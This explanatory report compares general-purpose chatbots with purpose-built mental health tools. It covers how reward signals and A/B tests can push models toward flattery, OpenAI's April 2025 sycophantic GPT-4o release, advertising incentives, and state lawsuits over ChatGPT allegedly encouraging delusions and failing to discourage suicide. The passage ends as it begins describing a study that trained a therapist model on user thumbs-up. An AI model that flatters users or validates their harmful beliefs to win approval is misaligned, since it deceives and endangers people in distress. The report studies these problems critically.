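# General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built mental health tools: design objectives and outcomes

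## What are the two kinds of chatbot, and who turns to them for support?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in writing or speech. People who feel anxious, low or lonely now confide in two kinds. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company offers for any task, such as drafting a letter, fixing code or planning a meal, and users can also bring up a divorce or a panic attack. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A purpose-built tool is a chatbot that its maker designs and offers for mental health support, whatever model it runs on. Woebot and Wysa came first. Newer ones include Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built, and Ash, from the New York company Slingshot AI. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are a separate product because they sell a relationship with an invented character, although many users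 also confide in them.

### How developers make a chatbot

Woebot and Wysa began as scripted chatbots. Their designers wrote the replies in advance and arranged them in a decision tree, in which the user's answer determined the next reply. Such programs are repetitive, but a person has checked every sentence they can produce. General-purpose assistants and many of the newer mental health tools run on a large language model, which generates a new reply each time.

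In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of websites, books and other writing. After each prediction, software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but this is not yet the same as answering someone. Given the line "I can't sleep and I feel worthless", it might continue with the next post in a forum thread or a page of a novel.

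Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a set of chosen examples much smaller than the original training data, usually conversations that contain the kind of reply they want. For a general assistant, the examples range from tax questions to poetry. Developers of a mental health tool can use dialogues written by clinicians or transcripts of real counselling.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a score for each, called the reward signal. The score can come from many sources, including people who read two replies and choose the better one, a second model that imitates such choices, users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and, in principle, a questionnaire on whether the user feels less depressed a month later. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, whether or not they serve the company's commercial goals or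 the user's health.

A developer can also steer a finished model without further training by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require the very large budget needed to pretrain a leading model.

### Where the line blurs

The two kinds overlap because of that difference in cost. Few makers of mental health tools can afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so many adapt a general one. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) describes MentaLLaMA, a research prototype made by fine-tuning Meta's general model LLaMA 2 on social media posts that experts had labelled. Older scripted products have moved the same way. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) notes that updated versions of existing mental health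 chatbots are now claimed to use large language models. Changing a general assistant's instructions can also bring it closer to a specialist tool. In one experiment that Purohit and Heuer cite, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave worse emotional support than human counsellors by default, but came closer to them in some scenarios after the researchers refined its instructions.

Definitions from within the field differ in strictness. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) sets three minimum conditions for a purpose-built tool. Its maker must have reshaped the underlying model through pretraining and fine-tuning for mental health; added safeguards specific to mental health and evaluated the system before release; and used reward signals that track health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, alongside or in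 place of engagement and user satisfaction. Stamatis worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a strict definition suits a company that trains its own model. A general model with a caring system prompt would not meet this definition, but a person looking for help would find both products under the same heading in an app store.

The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers tune general assistants to talk smoothly and hold a user's attention, not to be clinically accurate or keep patients safe. It says that purpose-built models should rest on specialised data, clinical knowledge and a design that puts safety first. This is a standard, and a product can be labelled a mental health tool without meeting it.

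### How researchers measure improvement

Most trials judge whether a chatbot makes people better by measuring symptoms with two short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 measures depression with a list of nine problems, such as poor sleep or loss of interest. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way with seven items, for a total between 0 and 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms on both questionnaires.

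A falling score by itself is weak evidence that a tool works, because people tend to sign up for a study when they feel bad, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Researchers therefore give the tool to a randomly chosen group of volunteers and compare them with the rest. Often the rest are a waiting-list control, who get the tool only after the study ends.

Suppose both groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 14. Eight weeks later the group with the chatbot averages 9 and the waiting list averages 12. The first group fell by 5 points, but 2 of those points would probably have gone without any chatbot, so the tool's own contribution is 3. To compare this with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If that spread is 6 points, the effect size is

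d = (12 − 9) / 6 = 0.5

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person with the chatbot does better than about 69% of those on the waiting list. Because d depends on the spread of scores as well as the gap, the same 3-point gap in a more uniform group, with a spread of 4, would give 0.75. People on a waiting list get nothing, so a good result against that comparison shows only that the tool is better than no support.

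### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. The two most reliable for American adults come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) and from the health policy organisation KFF (2026). McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of adolescents and young adults, and Becker's Behavioral Health reported their main result in *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, used a commercial online panel. Mental Health UK, a British charity, commissioned the poll reported in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. The insurer AXA ran an 18-country survey with the research firm Ipsos, and Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported the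 results in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*. Two studies looked at narrower groups. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, studied patients of a German clinic, and *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* studied people who already used generative AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
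|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Becker's Behavioral Health | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21, November 2025 | Using chatbots for mental health advice | 19% |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adult users of generative AI | Turning to it for emotional support or coping advice | 29% |
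| Diel and colleagues | 812 psychotherapy outpatients, October 2025–March 2026 | Ever consulting an AI chatbot about mental health | 30% |
| Ueda | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, October 2025 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns through AI at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over, October–November 2025 | Using a chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
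| Iraola Iribarren | 19,000 adults in 18 countries, January–February 2026 | Using AI tools for mental health-related questions | 63% |

Researchers often quote a range of a quarter to a half, as Diel and colleagues do in their review of earlier work, but that looks too high for the American population as a whole. Question wording explains part of the spread, since far more people have asked a chatbot something about mental health than would say they get emotional support from one. But wording cannot explain the gap between Ueda and KFF. Ueda asked about a typical week, which ought to produce a lower figure than KFF's question about the past year, yet Ueda's figure is twice as large. Age does not explain the gap either, because KFF found only 28% among adults under 30 and 18% among those aged 30 to 49.

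The difference more likely comes from who answered. KFF used people its pollsters had contacted at random by post or telephone. Ueda's respondents came from a panel of people paid to take online surveys, and their invitation described a study of mental health help-seeking. Of these respondents, 70% had seen a mental health professional at some point, and Ueda warns against reading the result as a national estimate. The better figure for American adults in general is between one in ten and one in six. The quarter-to-half range fits particular groups, especially people who are already unwell or already use AI. Among the AI users in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, the share rose to 47% for those in severe distress.

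In company records, these conversations are a small share of what assistants do. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who asks for fifty recipes and one piece of advice about a break-up counts in a survey as a user for emotional support, even though almost all of their requests are about something else.

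### Which kind they choose

The few surveys that separate the two kinds mostly find that more people use general-purpose chatbots for support. In the British poll, 66% reported using general-purpose chatbots and 29% reported using platforms specific to mental health, such as Wysa or Woebot. If those are percentages of users rather than of all adults, as the context suggests, roughly 24% of British adults have tried a general-purpose chatbot for support and 11% a purpose-built one. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 349 Belgians who used chatbots for mental health support. ChatGPT was used by 96% of the students and 87% of the general public, and nobody mentioned Woebot or Wysa. Neither is available in Dutch, so the Belgian result overstates the lead of general-purpose chatbots.

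An American survey seems to show the reverse, but the mental health apps it counted may include meditation timers and mood diaries with no chatbot in them. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, polled 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. About 30% had used a self-guided digital tool for their mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools*. Of those users, 60% had used a mental health app and 46% a general chatbot, according to TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use*. About one voter in seven had therefore used a general chatbot for their mental health, which is close to KFF's estimate.

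### Who they are and why they do it

Youth is the most consistent trait of people who turn to chatbots for support. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share of adults who say they get emotional support from chatbots falls from 20% among those under 30 to 2% among those aged 65 and over. In the German clinic, patients who had consulted a chatbot averaged 35 years of age and the rest 44 (d = 0.66). Distress is also associated with use. Ueda's respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of weekly use, after adjustment for age, income and other traits. In the United States, KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI, against 14% of insured adults.

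The evidence conflicts on whether men or women are more likely to use chatbots for support. In the British survey, 42% of men and 33% of women reported doing so, whereas in the German clinic, fewer than a fifth of men and about a third of women had consulted a chatbot. The two surveys reached different people. Men who avoid therapists may well talk to a chatbot, but a clinic survey would miss them.

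People say they turn to chatbots for support mostly because it is convenient. Among the Belgian public, 70% cited constant availability, 38% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, and 38% used one for everything, including mental health. That last reason favours general assistants, because the app is already on the phone. Stamatis and colleagues surveyed former users of Ash, a purpose-built tool that Slingshot withdrew from the UK in January 2026. Of the 157 who then used general assistants for support, 78% did so for instant access and 74% because of cost, while only 18% found them more helpful than the alternatives. The 18% figure deserves some caution, because Slingshot ran the survey itself and competes with these assistants, and just 5% of the people it invited replied.

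Only 7% of users in the American voter survey turned to digital tools because they could not find a provider, while 68% felt more comfortable with the tool than with speaking to someone in person. Access was a more common reason in Britain, where 24% of users named waiting lists. In Belgium, 42% of the public sample were already in treatment, and nearly two-thirds of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

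Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 British users with mental health conditions, who valued being able to talk at their own pace without being judged. They considered chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Of the 197 patients at the German clinic who answered a question about crisis use, 61% had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and two-thirds of those found it unhelpful.

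## How does pleasing users differ from gaining users?

A thumbs-up shows that a user was satisfied with a chatbot's reply, while retention is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. Satisfaction and retention often rise together, since few people return to a product that annoys them. But a reply can settle a question so well that the user has no reason to come back, and people return every night to things they wouldn't recommend. Neither satisfaction nor retention measures whether a depressed user has become less depressed.

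### Four levels of optimisation

Companies steer their general-purpose assistants at four levels. The lowest is training with reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries to reward ChatGPT for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for the model's behaviour, and that users like.

After engineers train several versions of a model with slightly different methods, the company runs an A/B test, in which different users get different versions and analysts compare how those users behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, which of two replies people prefer side by side, and usage patterns. The test doesn't change the models themselves, but it helps the company decide which one to give everybody.

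Product managers track measures of the whole service, chiefly retention and daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. OpenAI was late to adopt these measures. For a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT. He said the company's decision to hire an audience measurement firm in early 2023 was controversial because many colleagues cared whether a demonstration impressed people and saw no reason to count how many used it.

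At the top are the company's own goals: revenue, and user growth, meaning more people who use or pay for the product.

Only training changes the model, and OpenAI's list of rewarded qualities does not mention return visits or subscriptions. A growth goal can still shape the model indirectly. Executives want more daily users, so managers watch retention. In an A/B test, managers then see the candidate model with better retention as the winner, and engineers build the next update on it. After a few rounds, the model may have drifted towards replies that bring people back, even though training never directly rewarded replies for doing so.

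The measures also differ in speed. A thumbs-up takes seconds and a return visit takes a day or a week. A change on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 takes longer because both questionnaires cover the past two weeks. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year as ChatGPT's default, and a company working at that pace will find the fast measures much easier to use.

### What changing a weight does

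During training, software combines the separate reward signals into one score for each reply. The simplest way to write this is as a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal, such as a grader's judgement of accuracy or a prediction of whether the user would click thumbs-up. Each w is the weight engineers give that signal. Training adjusts the model to raise the average R over a very large number of conversations. OpenAI confirms that it uses several signals with relative weights but does not disclose the weights, and its actual formula may be more complicated than a sum.

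In a hypothetical case, a user writes that he will resign tomorrow and tell his manager exactly what he thinks of her. One reply urges him to wait and find another job first, and another cheers him on. Expert graders score the cautious reply 0.8 and the cheering one 0.5, but the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.4 for the cautious reply and 0.9 for the cheering one.

If the graders' signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the totals are

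cautious: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

cheering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

and training makes caution more likely. With both weights at 0.5, the totals become

cautious: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

cheering: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

and training now favours the cheering. The order flips once the thumbs signal carries more than 37.5% of the total weight. Nobody has added a reward for flattery, and the graders still prefer the cautious reply by the same margin as before.

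Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order, so a new signal dilutes the old ones even if engineers don't change the old weights. As the weight on approval rises, the model also reaches a threshold where it turns agreeable. This threshold differs by kind of conversation and is lowest where users want agreement most, which probably includes conversations about personal troubles. This makes the effect of a small change hard to predict, particularly when engineers combine several changes that each tested well alone.

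### Three versions, three winners

In another invented example, a user has left two months of post unopened for fear of the bills inside, and writes late one evening that they can't sleep. Version A explains which letters are likely to be urgent, drafts a message asking creditors for more time, and stops. Version B responds warmly to each worry and ends every reply with another question. Version C advises the user to open one envelope before bed and another each morning, because avoiding the pile keeps the fear going. The company gives each version to 1,000 people in this position.

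| Version (invented figures) | Thumbs-up | Back within a week | Average fall in GAD-7 anxiety score after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: settles the problem quickly | 82% | 35% | 2 points |
| B: prolongs the talk | 74% | 61% | 1 point |
| C: gives unwelcome advice | 58% | 44% | 4 points |

Version A gets the most approval and the fewest return visits, both because users got what they asked for. Version B has the best retention. Its users feel calmer for an evening, but they leave the envelopes unopened and are worried again the next night. Version C irritates many users because they wanted comfort and were given a chore, but those who follow the advice are less anxious a month later.

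A company would release A if it chose by thumbs-up ratings and B if it chose by return visits. C comes last even when the two percentages are added together, with 102 against 117 for A and 135 for B. A company would learn that C was the best of the three only if it sent out a questionnaire four weeks later, long after a week-long A/B test had ended.

This example uses figures chosen so that the measures rank the versions differently. A real version could score best on all three, and experiments are needed to determine how often approval and recovery diverge in distressed people.

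### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in user tests, then withdrew it within days. What is known about the training comes from OpenAI's account. The measured rise in return visits and most of the detail about the staff disagreement come from the Times reporting.

OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-4o, on users' preferences well before that spring. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes the method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Engineers turned those choices into a training signal, known internally as "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model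 told the Journal that early versions with a lot of this training gained little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one. Daily active users also rose, an increase one of these people called a "wow" bump.

A signal that rewarded the model for pleasing people therefore also gained users, even though no one rewarded the model for return visits. The evidence comes from unnamed employees' recollections, and the Journal did not publish the underlying figures. Some employees had warned that heavy use of these signals could make the model unsafe.

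The April update added another signal of the same type, drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This is the dilution in the weighted sum above, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test of how much each change contributed.

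Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of a model, and the company tested the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of the most successful version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account says that people who tried the model liked it but doesn't mention the daily return, though it lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

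The company then ran a final "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH tried too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. The checks also did not incorporate OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces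 other relationships or sources of help.

OpenAI's managers had good scores and happy test users, but a few experts were uneasy. The managers chose to launch, which the company later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints followed at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night because that was the quickest remedy. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

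OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but the Times reporting suggests that description was generous. The version was the March update, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

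Retention and user satisfaction both favoured HH in the A/B test, though people sometimes describe the case as one where retention was put ahead of satisfaction. The evidence against HH came from staff who had read the replies closely. The test also does not prove that flattery brought people back, because HH differed from its rivals in several ways, and better memory could also have made it more useful.

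The outcry after the release is harder to interpret. Users may tire of compliments they enjoyed at first, which a comparison of single replies would miss. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, supports this interpretation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use changes over time. But the users who complained most loudly may not have been typical, and neither account reports whether retention fell.

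OpenAI concluded that poor behaviour should block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its first statement also promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily when using feedback. That is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it still measures satisfaction, and version C in the invented example might lose on it too.

### Time spent, return visits and growth

Just over three months after the rollback, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

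The two statements are compatible because time spent and retention are different measures. Someone who checks in for four minutes every morning and evening spends little time with the product but has perfect daily retention. The promise about time may therefore sound broader to a worried parent than it is, because it still allows a product that people find hard to go a day without. Return visits are also ambiguous evidence of usefulness. A cook who comes back for another recipe was probably well served by the last one. But when a person comes back every night with the same fear, the return rate is the same whether they are getting support that helps them cope or relief that wears off by morning.

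Growth became more urgent for OpenAI that autumn. In August it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The new version, which the reporters describe as safer, was not appealing to users. A linked memo's goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

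A target of 5% is ordinary for a consumer business, and a company can reach it with faster replies or better images. This target is relevant to people in distress because Turley, in his message, connected slow growth with the character of a less flattering model. Altman went further in December. In a "code red" memo, details of which Schechner and colleagues obtained, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. Signals of this type had contributed to the April failure. An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that the model can be warmer without becoming overly agreeable. OpenAI also said that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful.

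By early 2026, OpenAI had taken users' fondness for GPT-4o's style into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's enthusiasm (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's growth goals were harder to meet. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a problem.

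In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), described a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract more users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more computing power. Annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Friar wrote that as these systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics. She was writing about work and everyday tasks, not therapy, but a clinician would want to ask about such a habit in a lonely patient.

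### Advertising

Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would test ads on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. The company promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also said that during the test it would not show ads to people under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

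OpenAI's advertising business grew fast. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads ran in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. Advertising revenue was still small, at about a twentieth of the company's total revenue rate for 2025.

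Advertising makes return visits more valuable to OpenAI. A subscriber pays the same fee whether they open ChatGPT twice a month or ten times a day, and the frequent user costs more to serve. With ads, each extra conversation is another chance to earn money. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's promise about time spent in ChatGPT harder to keep than its other advertising pledges.

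OpenAI later let advertisers pay only when someone clicks, and a click doesn't depend on how long the person has been talking. If the exclusion of mental health topics works, a long conversation about despair should earn nothing. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in October that the company's placement checks assess each conversation and help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" ones. That removes the most obvious reason to prolong a distressed conversation. But OpenAI still has another reason, because a person who gets into the habit of confiding in ChatGPT may later ask it about shoes and see an ad.

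OpenAI's early evidence on trust is limited. In March it reported that its ad pilot had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users dismissed few ads. Those results measure how users reacted to the ads, not whether ad revenue will influence which model wins an A/B test two years from now.

### What Anthropic and Google state

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* commits the company to keeping its assistant free of ads. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It adds that neither measure is necessarily aligned with being helpful, and that the most useful conversation might be a short one. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore stress, surroundings and habits, while one that depends on advertising also has to consider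 whether there is something to sell.

This statement is clearer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a very large free audience would. Subscriptions also depend on people coming back. In the statement, Anthropic gives its view of engagement as a goal but does not disclose which usage measures its product teams follow or how it chooses between candidate models. It also leaves open a change of policy and promises to explain its reasons if it makes one.

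Google's position is less explicit. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) reports that Google trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. It also describes protections intended to prevent emotional dependence in minors, such as avoiding language that simulates intimacy. The update gives no position on time spent or return visits as measures of success. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that AI could repeat social media's pattern of addiction and manipulation, according to Windows Central. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reports user growth, and announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That figure is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

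Google appears to be moving towards OpenAI's position on advertising. In January 2026 Hassabis said that Gemini had "no plans" for ads, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) he questioned how ads fit an assistant that is supposed to work for the individual. Eleven months later Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The listing described using context from several messages to match a user with an ad. Hassabis's "no plans" statement is therefore out of date, although the listing doesn't guarantee a product and Google may yet exclude sensitive subjects, as OpenAI did.

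### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

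The suits also allege that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite as evidence the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the number of suits adds political weight but does not reflect eight independent investigations.

The public record of the April update supports part of the claim about motive. OpenAI released a flattering model after tests in which people came back to it more often, and after staff had expressed doubts. The record does not show that anyone set out to make people dependent, and the rollback within days counts against that. However, the company then returned to a version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic. A court may learn more from internal messages about how managers weighed the return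 rate than from anything the company has published.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The report noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The states answered that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had said the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

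## What does rewarding approval do to people in distress?

The argument against training chatbots on approval is that people give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them, so training on those ratings makes it agree more. It would then also agree with beliefs that are part of an illness, and so strengthen them. Someone with depression might say that nothing will ever improve, someone with anxiety that it is safer to stay at home, and someone losing touch with reality that the neighbours are listening through the wall. Each step of this argument could fail even if the one before it holds. Researchers have good evidence that people like agreement, weaker evidence about how much training increases a chatbot's agreement, and very little about how that agreement affects people who are ill.

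### Do people rate agreement more highly?

People prefer replies that agree with them, up to a point. Sharma and colleagues analysed choices between side-by-side replies that Anthropic had collected for training. They found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

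People also prefer approval when they ask about personal problems. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with 2,405 American adults. Participants got replies that either approved or disapproved of what they had done in a dispute. Those who got approval rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

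In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

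Users do not always prefer a more agreeable chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already measurably sycophantic, with a version they had instructed to be more so. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Existing models may already be close to the level of flattery people like best.

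The appeal of a friendly manner also fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that it acted more or less like a friend, with jokes, simulated emotion and stories about itself. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Users never found the friendly versions more helpful, but they felt sadder when conversations with them ended, and that difference from the cold versions grew.

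The trial concerned friendliness, which is different from agreement, but it shows that people's ratings after a first conversation can badly overstate how much they will like a chatbot's manner a month later. Most training data comes from similarly early and brief judgements.

### How training magnifies a small preference

When people's ratings slightly favour agreement, a model trained on them can come to favour it strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The bias in people's comparisons carries over into the reward signal, and the model learns to follow that signal. The standard mathematics of RLHF can be used to estimate roughly how large the effect is.

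Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A reward signal fitted to those choices gives agreement a bonus, δ, of about 0.2, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by

e^(δ/β)

where β is a setting for how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Say the model agreed half the time at the start. With β at 0.5, it ends up agreeing 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time, although the raters' taste for agreement is as mild as before. Real reward signals also punish errors and unsafe advice, so the sum explains the mechanism and predicts nothing about a particular product.

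Measurements on finished models are less consistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models by Hong and colleagues, in which training on instructions and preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in step-by-step reasoning helped models resist it. Other studies disagree, and the paper attributes part of the disagreement to a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. A model may change its answer because it gives the objection great weight, or because it only slightly favoured the answer to begin with. Later training affects how strongly a model favours its answer far more than how much weight it gives the objection, so a rise in changed answers does not by itself prove that a model has learned to defer.

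### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most directly relevant to therapy. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In one of their four settings, the model played a therapist to clients who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. A second copy of Llama played the client and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the therapist model on these ratings.

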